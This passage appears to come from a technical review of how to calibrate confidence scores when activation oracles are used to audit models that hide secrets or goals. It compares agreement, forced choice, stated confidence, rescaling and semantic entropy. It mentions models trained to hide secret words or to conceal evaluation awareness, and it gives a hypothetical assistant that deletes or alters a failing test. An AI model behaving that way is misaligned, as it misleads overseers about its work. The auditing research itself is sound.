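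They tested the rule by tuning the temperature on 1, 5 or 10 randomly chosen secret words and computing the ECE on the remaining words, averaged over 200 such choices. On Gemma-3-27B, five words reduced the ECE from 0.135 to 0.124, and ten reduced it only to 0.122. On Qwen3-8B, the default temperature was already the best, with an ECE of 0.057 on the full set, and tuning on five words gave a slightly worse average of 0.075. Tuning could help most on an oracle such as Gemma-2-9B, whose ECE is 0.177 at the default temperature and 0.040 at its best. Torrielli and colleagues conclude that five labelled words are enough.

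Tuning the temperature on five words takes more data than it might seem. Each word requires a target model with a known secret, and the benchmark has 300 samples per word, so five words supply 1,500 labelled samples and require 30,000 generations at every temperature the auditor tries. An auditor could train such models, as researchers have done, but would then have to assume that a temperature tuned on them also suits the model and question under investigation.

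One of the study's side experiments gives reason to doubt that assumption. When the researchers limited the test on Qwen3-8B to the words "snow" and "ship", the ECE at temperature 1 was 0.213, almost four times its value on all 20 words. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduced it to 0.139, and raising it to 1.5 increased it to 0.244. This suggests that agreement was too low. Both words are easy for this oracle, which gets them right 73% and 58% of the time. A temperature that suits the average word therefore probably makes readings of easy words look less reliable than they are, and it would make readings of hard words look more reliable than they are. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell whether it is easy or hard.

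### Choosing the number of samples

Since the cost of generation grows in proportion to *k*, Torrielli and colleagues checked how much of the signal survives with fewer samples. They recomputed the score from the first 3, 5 or 10 of the 20 saved answers, using the temperature with the lowest ECE for each oracle among those up to 1.5. Each cell gives the ECE followed by the AUROC:

| Samples | Qwen3-8B (*T* = 1.0) | Qwen3.6-27B (*T* = 1.5) | Gemma-2-9B (*T* = 1.5) | Gemma-3-27B (*T* = 1.3) |
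|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.240 / 0.808 | 0.313 / 0.735 | 0.307 / 0.698 | 0.223 / 0.814 |
| 5 | 0.131 / 0.823 | 0.204 / 0.766 | 0.198 / 0.745 | 0.110 / 0.824 |
| 10 | 0.069 / 0.835 | 0.131 / 0.797 | 0.101 / 0.739 | 0.097 / 0.853 |
| 20 | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.103 / 0.812 | 0.054 / 0.748 | 0.117 / 0.876 |

Ten samples provide most of the benefit with half the compute. With three samples, the scores are badly calibrated on every oracle, but they still rank readings much better than chance.

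Taking more samples also makes the most common answer more accurate. Going from three samples to 20 raises its accuracy from 10.7% to 20.6% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 11.2% to 21.4% on Gemma-2-9B. The high temperature probably explains much of this. At 1.5, answers vary so much that three samples may all differ, and the "most common" answer is then just one of the three. With 20 samples, the oracle's most likely word has more chances to recur. Qwen3-8B, sampled at temperature 1, loses a smaller share of its accuracy when the number of samples drops from 20 to three, falling from 40.2% to 28.5%. An auditor who raises the temperature to improve calibration therefore shouldn't also cut the number of samples.

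Gemma-3-27B is an exception to the general trend. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.097 with 10 samples to 0.117 with 20. Two errors may have been offsetting each other at 10 samples. Small samples inflate the agreement rate, while a temperature of 1.3 may make it slightly too low for many of this oracle's readings. With 20 samples, the inflation is smaller and would offset less of the second error.

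### Power sampling

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so it can give a misleading picture of which complete answers the oracle favours. Suppose an answer begins with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. After A, the oracle is equally likely to continue in any of six ways, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.1. After B, there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them, which raises the chance of starting with A to 0.69 even though the most likely complete answer starts with B.

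Power sampling sharpens the probability of the whole answer instead. It draws an answer *x* in proportion to its original probability raised to a power *α*:

$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}$$

With *α* = 2, the six answers that start with A share 27% of the probability, and the one that starts with B has 73%.

Drawing from this distribution directly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, so the method uses a Markov chain. The chain starts with one answer and repeatedly proposes a replacement, sampled from the oracle at a low temperature. If *q* is the probability of making a given proposal, the chain moves from *x* to *x′* with probability

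$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

Torrielli and colleagues computed two confidence scores from this process: the share of proposals that a chain accepts and the agreement among the final answers of ten chains.

The acceptance rate was almost useless as a measure of confidence. Across three settings on the two Qwen oracles, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 and its ECE between 0.54 and 0.75. At lower proposal temperatures, the chain accepted more proposals for both correct and incorrect readings, which made the two groups harder to separate.

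The formula helps explain the failure. The experiments pair each power *α* with a proposal temperature of 1/*α*. For a single-token answer, sampling at that temperature already produces answers in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$. The terms in the fraction then cancel, and the chain accepts every proposal, whether the oracle puts most of its probability on one word or spreads it evenly over 20. With longer answers the terms no longer cancel exactly, but the acceptance rate still reflects how well the proposals fit the sharpened distribution rather than how strongly the oracle favours one answer.

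Agreement across chains works better because it again counts how often the same answer recurs. At *α* = 2, its AUROC was 0.803 on Qwen3-8B, 0.858 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.808 on Gemma-3-27B. Its ECE was higher than with ordinary resampling on every oracle, reaching 0.263 on Qwen3-8B and 0.390 on Qwen3.6-27B. At *α* = 8, all ten chains ended on the answer that the oracle gives when it always picks the most probable token, so the agreement rate was 1 for both right and wrong readings.

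The chains take about five times as long as ordinary resampling, with little benefit. On Qwen3.6-27B, their AUROC is 0.007 higher than that of ordinary samples at temperature 1, but ordinary samples at temperature 0.5 do slightly better than either, at 0.864. Torrielli and colleagues point out that power sampling suits problems where several answers are plausible, as in long chains of reasoning. The secret-word task has one correct word, and the oracle usually gives one answer a much higher probability than the others.

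### Discarding readings with low agreement

An auditor can also use agreement as a filter, without reading it as a probability. For the filter in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which keeps an item only if at least eight of ten samples agree, the full breakdown of 1,000 items is as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Discarded | 283 | 523 | 806 |
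| All | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The filter removes 98% of the wrong readings but also 61% of the right ones. About 35% of the discarded readings were correct, so low agreement is a reason to withhold judgement rather than a sign that the reading is false. Bauer and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between precision and the share of correct readings kept, so an auditor who can tolerate more errors can lower the threshold and recover some of the 283 correct readings that were discarded.

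That number is somewhat uncertain because Bauer and colleagues describe the 46.6% baseline as "unfiltered single-token accuracy" and do not explain how the oracle produced those answers or how they scored them. The filter keeps or discards the most common of ten answers, and 46.6% may not be the accuracy of that answer. If the most common answer were right 40% of the time, the filter would discard 217 correct readings, and at 50% it would discard 317. The mix of correct and incorrect readings among the 194 kept doesn't depend on the baseline.

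The argument from agreement depends on how often unsupported readings agree, which can be estimated from the table. About 39% of right readings and about 2% of wrong ones pass the filter, so a right reading is roughly 19 times as likely to pass. The 2% figure changes little if the true baseline is 40% or 50%. This is good evidence that the oracle seldom gives the same wrong word consistently on this task.

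However, high precision on one task doesn't carry over to a harder one. Suppose an oracle is right on only 100 of 1,000 items, and right and wrong readings pass at the same rates as before. The filter would keep 39 right readings and 19 wrong ones, for a precision of 68%. The share of wrong readings that pass could also be higher on a harder task.

The threshold also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle's agreement rates differ from its accuracy by about 61 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.8 would let through many wrong readings. An auditor who changes the oracle or the temperature needs to choose the threshold again, preferably on labelled examples.

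Because some secret words are much harder than others, the readings that pass the filter are probably concentrated on the easy ones. A filter that keeps 19.4% of items overall might keep most readings of one target model and none of another. An auditor investigating only the second model would then have no answer.

### What one-word answers leave out

The results so far come from tests that ask for one noun, and the scoring makes agreement easier to measure than it would be in an audit. Torrielli and colleagues class resampling as a free-text method that needs no list of possible answers, and the oracle isn't given one, but the program that reduces each output to a word uses the list of 20 candidates. It can match "moon" with "The secret word is moon" because "moon" is on the list. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding would need another way to match answers, and matching errors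 would change the agreement rate.

The program also marks near-synonyms as wrong, such as when the secret is "flame" and the oracle answers "fire". Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy would change if such answers received credit. Calibration could change too, because samples split between "flame" and "fire" count as disagreement even though the words have similar meanings.

Unlike a one-word answer, a longer answer can make several claims, and samples may agree on some but not others. Suppose that 20 samples all say the target model has a hidden goal, but ten say the goal is to make money and ten say it is to avoid shutdown. A single agreement rate for the whole answer would hide the fact that the samples agree completely on the first claim and are evenly split on the second. Torrielli and colleagues did not test answers that contain several claims, hedges or explanations,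 and they do not assume that their results apply to such answers.

Vague answers could make agreement misleading even when every sample is true. If an oracle reported in all 20 samples that the target is "working through a problem", the agreement rate would be 1, but the auditor would learn almost nothing. The secret-word task marks generic replies as wrong, but an open-ended audit has no answer key to do this. The resampling experiments also do not cover the invented details that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes, so they do not show whether an oracle invents the same details each time. If it does, agreement would not expose them.

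The task also excludes text inversion, in which the oracle only reconstructs the nearby words. On an ordinary passage, such an oracle could give the same correct answer in every sample. High agreement would then be good evidence that the answer is correct, but not that the target model represents anything beyond the text.

All four oracles in the calibration study were trained with methods based on Karvonen and colleagues' recipe, and all the prompts and secret words are in English. Bauer and colleagues recommend their filter for any oracle that researchers use to find specific facts, but their evidence comes from the secret-word task. They also suggest using agreement to help train oracles, though they have not tried it. This would involve sampling many NLA descriptions of the same activation and writing training questions about the topics that recur.

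## Other confidence scores compared with agreement

Agreement takes up to twenty generations per reading. Torrielli and colleagues also tested four scores that need no repeated sampling, on the same four oracles and the same 6,000 samples. Each cell below gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order:

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 0.414 / 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.234 / 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.217 / 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.433 / 0.151 / 0.905 |
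| Forced choice among 20 words | 0.646 / 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.533 / 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.590 / 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.550 / 0.131 / 0.959 |
| Written number | 0.414 / 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.234 / 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.217 / 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.433 / 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.414 / 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.232 / 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.217 / 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.433 / 0.088 / 0.813 |

Forced choice produces its own answer. The other scores all rate the same answer, which the oracle generates by taking the most probable token at each step, so their accuracies are almost identical.

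### The probability of the answer word

An oracle computes a probability for every token it writes, so this score costs nothing beyond the answer itself. A program locates the answer word $\hat{a}$ in the output and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

$$c = \prod_{t \in \hat{a}} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A word's confidence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question, the activations and the text already written. For example, a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.72.

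Torrielli and colleagues expected the score to be too low because it covers only one way of writing the answer, and it was too low on the two Qwen oracles. Its AUROC is within 0.02 of agreement's on three oracles, sometimes above and sometimes below, so one generation ranks readings about as well there as twenty. On Gemma-2-9B its AUROC is clearly worse, at 0.67 against 0.72, even though its ECE on that oracle is the lowest in the table.

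Like agreement, the score fails when the oracle strongly favours a wrong answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* examines how spread out the probabilities were in oracles with a blind spot for one concept. These oracles often still put most of the probability on a wrong word.

### Forced choice among listed candidates

If an auditor can list the possible answers, the oracle doesn't need to write anything. Torrielli and colleagues force each of the 20 candidate words in turn as the answer, compute its probability *P*(*w*), and divide by the total for the list *L*:

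$$c(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v \in L} P(v)}$$

Forced choice takes the word with the highest score as the reading and that score as the confidence. This raises accuracy on every oracle and more than doubles it on Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B. If an auditor keeps only the more confident half of the readings, at least 90% of them are correct on each of the four oracles. When the researchers resampled the secret words, messages and questions together, forced choice had a higher AUROC than agreement every time, and a higher AUROC than the answer-word probability at least 98% of the time, so its advantage does not depend on a few words.

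The gain comes from removing generic replies. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers name none of the 20 candidate words. The oracle instead writes "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In 32% to 48% of these cases, depending on the oracle, the top-scoring candidate was the secret word. For example, suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.60, "password" 0.36, "moon" 0.03, and the other 19 candidates a total of 0.01. Its free-text answer is "secret", but its forced-choice answer is "moon", with a confidence of 75% because "moon" has 0.03 of the 0.04 probability given to the candidates.

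Torrielli and colleagues explain this as surface form competition, a term from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so a correct option can lose probability to strings that aren't among the options. In an example from the 2021 paper, a person wants to submerge himself in water and the right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "bathtub". Generic replies such as "I don't know" have a similar effect. For the oracles, the competition comes mostly from generic answers such as "secret" rather than from other names for the moon.

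The distinction matters because forced choice removes generic replies but doesn't credit synonyms. If the secret is "flame", any probability on "fire" is lost. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when such losses cannot change the result. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two most probable options on the list, the choice is safe when

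$$1 - \sum_{v \in L} P(v) < P(w_1) - P(w_2)$$

In the "moon" example, the left side is 0.96 and the right side is at most 0.03, so the condition fails. The choice is sound only because the missing probability is on generic words rather than on a synonym for another candidate. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that moving probability onto the listed options lowered accuracy for some language models, so the improvement on these oracles was not guaranteed.

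Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability without the question, which corrects for words that are common anyway. For an oracle, the equivalent would be to divide by the word's probability with no activation injected. The forced choice that Torrielli and colleagues tested doesn't include this step.

#### What twenty samples miss

In 44% to 64% of cases, depending on the oracle, none of the 20 answers sampled at temperature 1 named the secret word. Forced choice still picked out the word in 23% to 30% of those cases. Multiplying the two figures for each oracle shows that in 10% to 18% of all cases, the oracle had usable information about the word but never wrote it.

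In the "moon" example, the correct word has a probability of 0.03, so there is a 54% chance that it won't appear in 20 samples. It would almost certainly appear in several hundred, but the most common answer would still be "secret", and the agreement rate would approach 0.60. More sampling wouldn't move the correct answer up from third place. So if the oracle repeatedly fails to name something, an auditor can't conclude that the activation lacks it, or even that the oracle can't read it.

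#### What the list has to contain

Forced-choice confidence is relative to the list of candidates, which in this test always included the correct word. If the correct word had been missing, the 20 scores would still have added up to 1, and a wrong word might have received most of the total. A high score is evidence that a candidate has more support than the others on the list, but not necessarily that it is right.

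Comparing scores across a complete list of possible answers helps little when the oracle can't read the property in question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply whenever it recognised a test, while keeping any mention of testing out of its reasoning. They gave an oracle activations from before the sign appeared, asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the scores of the two answers. The best of 18 ways of reading those scores predicted the sign with a median AUROC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. The same base model without the oracle's training reached 0.580.

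### Written confidence and label probabilities

Torrielli and colleagues get a written confidence score by letting the oracle answer, then asking "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" with the activations still in place. The score is almost constant. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample, so its ECE equals the share of answers that were wrong and its AUROC is 0.5. For the target model hiding "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle reported 100% for both the correct and the incorrect reading, while agreement was 75% for the correct one and 10% for the incorrect one. Over all its samples, the Qwen oracle's AUROC is below 0.5 because its reported confidence was, on average, higher when it was wrong.

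The label method asks nearly the same question but uses the probabilities of possible answers instead of a written reply. The researchers offer five labels from "very low" to "very high", compute the probability of each, and rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1. "Very high" is the most probable label on nearly every sample, so a written label would be as uninformative as the written number. The useful signal is how much more probable "very high" is than the other labels. For example, the oracle would write "very high" both for a reading where that label has a probability of 0.9 and for one where it has a probability of 0.6.

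An auditor can turn the five probabilities into one score in several ways. Before any rescaling, the probability of "very high" was the best calibrated of all the scores on both 27B oracles, but its ECE on Qwen3-8B was 0.425. Averaging the labels, with values from 0.1 for "very low" to 0.9 for "very high", gave a slightly better AUROC on every oracle and an ECE of 0.32 or more. Without labelled readings, an auditor couldn't tell which case applied to a new oracle.

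Torrielli and colleagues attribute the useless number to chat models' habit of expressing high confidence whatever they are asked. Several studies of ordinary language models fit this explanation. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a linear probe on a model's hidden states predicted whether its reasoning was correct with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for incorrect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report that stated confidence and accuracy lie along almost unrelated directions inside the model, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this a readout failure, meaning that the information exists inside the model but doesn't reach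 the text. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) proposes more specifically that stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether an answer looks plausible. Such a check would pass both the right noun and a wrong one, because they look equally plausible.

Training can make written probabilities more informative. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B has a separate role in which it answers questions about its own behaviour, such as whether it had just lied or flattered the user. Reinforcement learning that partly rewarded accurate probabilities raised the mean AUROC of its written estimates from 0.719 to 0.823. The token probabilities of the two possible answers were still more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.907. The researchers suspect that a single written number is too coarse, but the difference may also come from reasoning, which the model did only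 before writing a number. An activation oracle on the same tasks reached 0.796 from token probabilities.

### Rescaling with labelled readings

An auditor who has readings with known answers can fit a function that converts a raw confidence *c* into a realistic one. Torrielli and colleagues compared four kinds. In the table, logit(*c*) is log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), σ is the inverse of that function, and the remaining letters are numbers fitted to the data:

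| Method | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(*c*) / *τ*) |
| Platt scaling | σ(*a* · logit(*c*) + *b*) |
| Beta calibration | σ(*a* · log *c* − *b* · log(1 − *c*) + *d*) |
| Isotonic regression | any function of *c* that never decreases |

Temperature scaling adjusts a finished score and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. It is the most limited of the four methods because it leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged and can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. On Gemma-2-9B, where the written number is nearly always 100 and the oracle is usually wrong, the ECE is 0.455 after temperature scaling and 0.013 after Platt scaling.

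That last figure comes from a random split, in which the researchers fitted the function on half of the samples and tested it on the other half. Every secret word then appears in both halves. They also tried a split by word, fitting on ten of the words and testing on the other ten, which is closer to an audit because the auditor's target holds a secret that isn't among the labelled examples. The table gives the ECE after Platt scaling, first on the random split and then on the split by word:

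| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 0.018 / 0.128 | 0.030 / 0.030 | 0.026 / 0.101 | 0.021 / 0.040 |
| Agreement at temperature 1 | 0.024 / 0.094 | 0.027 / 0.012 | 0.010 / 0.099 | 0.020 / 0.035 |
| Forced choice | 0.016 / 0.040 | 0.024 / 0.036 | 0.019 / 0.097 | 0.012 / 0.016 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.026 / 0.152 | 0.041 / 0.057 | 0.030 / 0.128 | 0.024 / 0.085 |
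| Written number | 0.009 / 0.219 | 0.017 / 0.035 | 0.013 / 0.139 | 0.009 / 0.110 |

Every score looks well calibrated on the random split, even the written number, which contains almost no information. Calibration errors are often several times larger on new words.

The written number hardly varies, so the function fitted to it can only learn the average accuracy on the ten labelled words. For Qwen3-8B, the errors before rescaling imply that the oracle was right about 52% of the time on those words and about 31% of the time on the ten test words, so the rescaled confidence was too high by about 21 percentage points on the test words. For Qwen3.6-27B, the two groups of words happened to be about equally hard, which probably explains much of the good transfer. The researchers drew only one split by word, and another could give quite different figures.

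Rescaling can even make calibration worse. On the test words, it raised the ECE of agreement on Qwen3-8B from 0.061 to 0.094 and the ECE of the answer-word probability on Gemma-2-9B from 0.072 to 0.101. Torrielli and colleagues conclude that, with enough labels, a rescaled answer-word probability is about as good as agreement and needs a twentieth as many generations. This holds on the random split, but on new words the rescaled probability has a higher error than rescaled agreement on all four oracles, though only slightly higher on the two Gemma oracles.

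### Choosing a score

An auditor who can list the possible answers should use forced choice, with or without labelled readings. This fits earlier, tentative evidence from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, where an oracle did better than a text-only model on 15 multiple-choice questions.

Researchers who have labelled readings but no list can use agreement at a tuned sampling temperature or, if twenty generations take too much compute, a rescaled answer-word probability. The labelled readings should cover many different secrets, because thousands of samples from a few words are little help in predicting how hard the next one will be. For researchers with neither a list nor labels, Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement at temperature 1. Its highest ECE on any of the four oracles is 0.177, compared with 0.255 for the answer-word probability and higher values for the other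 free-text scores.

An auditor searching for an unknown hidden goal is in this last position. A list of suspected goals may omit the real one, and any labelled readings would have to come from models with other goals. The auditor mainly needs a good order in which to check readings by hand, and both agreement and the answer-word probability provide one without labels. On the least favourable oracle, the answer-word probability ranks a correct reading above an incorrect one about two times in three.

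A reading such as "the model is trying to please the user" has no single answer word whose probability an auditor could look up, and the probability of the whole sentence depends heavily on its phrasing. Agreement can be measured without an answer word, but the auditor needs a way to decide whether two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

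## Grouping free-text answers by meaning

When readings are whole sentences, two samples rarely use the same words, so counting identical answers finds almost no agreement even if every sample makes the same claim. For ordinary language models, researchers instead group answers that mean the same thing and measure how widely the samples spread over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced this measure, called semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to paragraphs and tested it on more models.

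### The semantic-entropy algorithm

Applied to a decoder, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample *M* readings of the same activation in answer to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Put the first reading in a group, then compare each later reading with the first member of every existing group. A classifier judges whether each text entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. If the entailment holds in both directions, the reading joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
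3. Compute the probability $p_c$ of each group *c*.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The classifier receives the question along with the answers, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?"

The simpler way to do step 3 is to count samples, so a group with $n_c$ readings has a probability of $n_c/M$. The other way is to add up the probabilities the model gave to the readings in the group and divide by the total for all the sampled readings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers into a group with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33.

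Semantic entropy is 0 when all *M* readings fall into one group and ln *M* when each has its own, which is 2.30 for ten readings. It can rank readings, but it isn't a probability, so an auditor would have to rescale it before computing a calibration error. The share of the largest group is already on a scale from 0 to 1, and is the agreement rate with groups in place of identical answers. Unlike the largest share, entropy also depends on how the readings outside the largest group are divided. If six of ten readings agree, the largest share is 0.6, but the entropy is 0.67 if the other four form one group and 1.23 if they all differ.

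### Ten readings of one activation

Suppose that a coding assistant is dealing with a failing test, and a researcher asks an oracle ten times what the assistant will do about it. The table shows ten invented readings, sorted by the action they describe:

| Action | Readings |
|---|---|
| Change the expected value | "It will change the value the test expects." (twice); "The model plans to alter the test's expected value." |
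| Delete the test | "It will delete the failing test."; "The model is going to remove the failing test."; "It intends to get rid of the failing test." |
| Fix the function | "It will fix the bug in the function."; "The model plans to correct the function's bug."; "It is going to repair the bug in the function." |
| Ask for help | "It will ask the user for help." |

The scores depend on what counts as the same answer:

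| Rule for a match | Group sizes | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 2 and eight of 1 | 0.2 | 2.16 |
| Same action | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| Tampering with the test, fixing the function, or asking for help | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Responding to the failing test | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Under exact matching, the oracle seems to answer almost at random. Two-way entailment gives the "same action" row, because deleting a test doesn't entail changing its expected value, or vice versa. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant will cheat would do better to group all forms of tampering together, which shows that six of the ten readings predict tampering. In the last row, the readings agree completely, but on a claim the auditor already knew.

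Requiring entailment in both directions also separates a general reading from a compatible but more specific one. For short answers about claims in longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The grouping can then depend on the order of the readings. Suppose the tenth reading were "It will tamper with the failing test" instead of "It will ask the user for help." If this reading came first, all six readings about changing or deleting the test would join its group, and the entropy would be 0.61. If it came last, those six would already be in two groups, it would join only one of them, and the entropy would be 1.09.

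### Results on ordinary language models

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Counting the samples in each group worked about as well as adding up their probabilities. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives more recent AUROCs for one of the same models, Falcon-7B-Instruct, ranging from 0.665 on general-knowledge questions to 0.831 on biomedical ones. The counting version is within 0.013 of the probability version on all five question sets.

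Later work has tried to use fewer samples and to handle longer answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, developed a Bayesian estimate that is more accurate for a given number of samples, and they drew extra samples for harder questions. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models write longer sentences, because it ignores how similar the answers are within a group and how far apart the groups are.

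How answers are compared may be a bigger weakness than the entropy formula. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, built sets of 1,000 answer pairs to test comparison methods. Entailment classifiers gave pairs of correct answers an average similarity of only 0.29 when one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. A general-purpose text encoder made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. An encoder they trained to compare answers to the same question reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

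Kuhn and colleagues had found their entailment classifier much more reliable. It matched hand labels 92.7% and 95.5% of the time on two sets of questions. The difference may arise because Hoche and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult pairs. Decoder readings vary a lot in length and detail, so pairs of them are probably closer to the difficult ones.

Better grouping doesn't expose errors that a model makes consistently. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared semantic entropy with linear probes trained to recognise correct answers. The probes did far better than semantic entropy on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but tied with it on standard questions.

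### Vague readings

Vague readings can look certain because they may all fall into one group. Jakkli and colleagues measured how common vague readings are by questioning an oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning by Qwen3-32B, on subjects including geometry, physics and logic. Claude Opus, acting as judge, classed 38 of the 77 answers (49.4%) as vague or generic. This counts individual answers, so it doesn't show whether repeated samples would be equally vague or would match each other.

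If they did match, the apparent quality of semantic entropy would depend on how researchers graded them, even if the oracle's answers stayed the same. Suppose that half of 100 readings are vague and have an entropy of 0. Of the 50 specific readings, 25 are right with an entropy of 0.5, and 25 are wrong with an entropy of 1.5. If the vague readings count as correct, the AUROC is 1. If they count as wrong, as generic replies do on the secret-word task, the AUROC drops to 0.33, because two thirds of the readings graded wrong have the lowest entropy.

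A grader can avoid this by scoring vagueness separately from truth. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, told the model grading their NLA descriptions to give almost no credit to statements like "this is a text about a topic". They still found that an NLA could become more accurate by becoming vaguer. For a notice about a Korean-language event that offered Cornell gift cards, their ordinary NLA mentioned both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. A version rewarded for true claims throughout training wrote "likely university setting" instead. Repeated samples from that version might all agree yet tell an auditor less than samples from the ordinary NLA, which might name several universities.

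Comparing readings of different activations could reveal this kind of agreement. If an oracle reports that "the model is working through a problem" for a geometry proof and also for a logic puzzle, the reading doesn't distinguish the two activations. Mutual information, a standard measure from information theory, expresses this as a difference between two entropies:

$$I = H(\text{groups over all activations}) - \text{average } H(\text{groups for one activation})$$

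The first term pools the readings of all the activations before computing the entropy. If every reading of both activations is the vague one, both terms are 0, and so is *I*. If all the readings of the first activation mention geometry and all those of the second mention a logic puzzle, the average entropy per activation is still 0, but the pooled entropy is 0.69, so *I* is 0.69. The measure would also detect an oracle that always answers "secret". However, it describes a set of readings, so it can't provide a confidence score for a single reading.

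### Splitting a description into claims

An NLA description usually mixes true and false claims. Two complete descriptions almost never entail each other, so ten samples would form ten groups, with an entropy of 2.30, whether they differed in every claim or only in one invented name. The descriptions have to be split into individual claims before grouping can help.

Farquhar and colleagues faced the same problem with biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. Repeated versions of a biography would be hard to compare, because one might cover the person's family and the next their profession. They therefore used a language model to split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, the model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They computed the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original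 claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. Most of the method's errors came from questions that were not about the claim's main point.

A researcher could use this procedure with an oracle by asking each question about the same activation, which would take 18 generations per claim. The procedure doesn't work with an ordinary NLA, because its prompt has no place for a question. The researcher could instead sample several descriptions and count how many contain each claim.

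Tomov and colleagues provide a way to turn such counts into an uncertainty score. They represent each answer as a set of elements and compute the share of samples $q_k$ that include element *k*. The uncertainty of the whole set is

$$U = \sum_k \min(q_k,\, 1 - q_k)$$

Each element adds nothing if all the samples include it or none do, and adds the most, 0.5, if half of them do. The best combined answer under this measure contains the elements that appear in at least half the samples. Here is how it might work for ten invented descriptions of an activation from a text about Korean history:

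| Claim | Share of samples | Added uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 1.0 | 0 |
| The style is that of a formal chronicle | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The text names a king | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The text names King Jungjong | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The text quotes a royal order | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total is 1.0, and the combined description would keep the first three claims. An auditor can also use each claim's share as its confidence score, which a single entropy for the whole description can't provide.

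Scores of this type predicted quality better than semantic entropy and other existing methods on four of five kinds of output from ordinary language models, which included lists of answers and summaries. They were only competitive with those methods on questions with a single answer.

Of the six NLA descriptions that don't name Jungjong, some may name another king, while others may leave the name out because their limited space went to something else. Only a different name in the same role counts against the claim, so an auditor should count contradictions separately from omissions.

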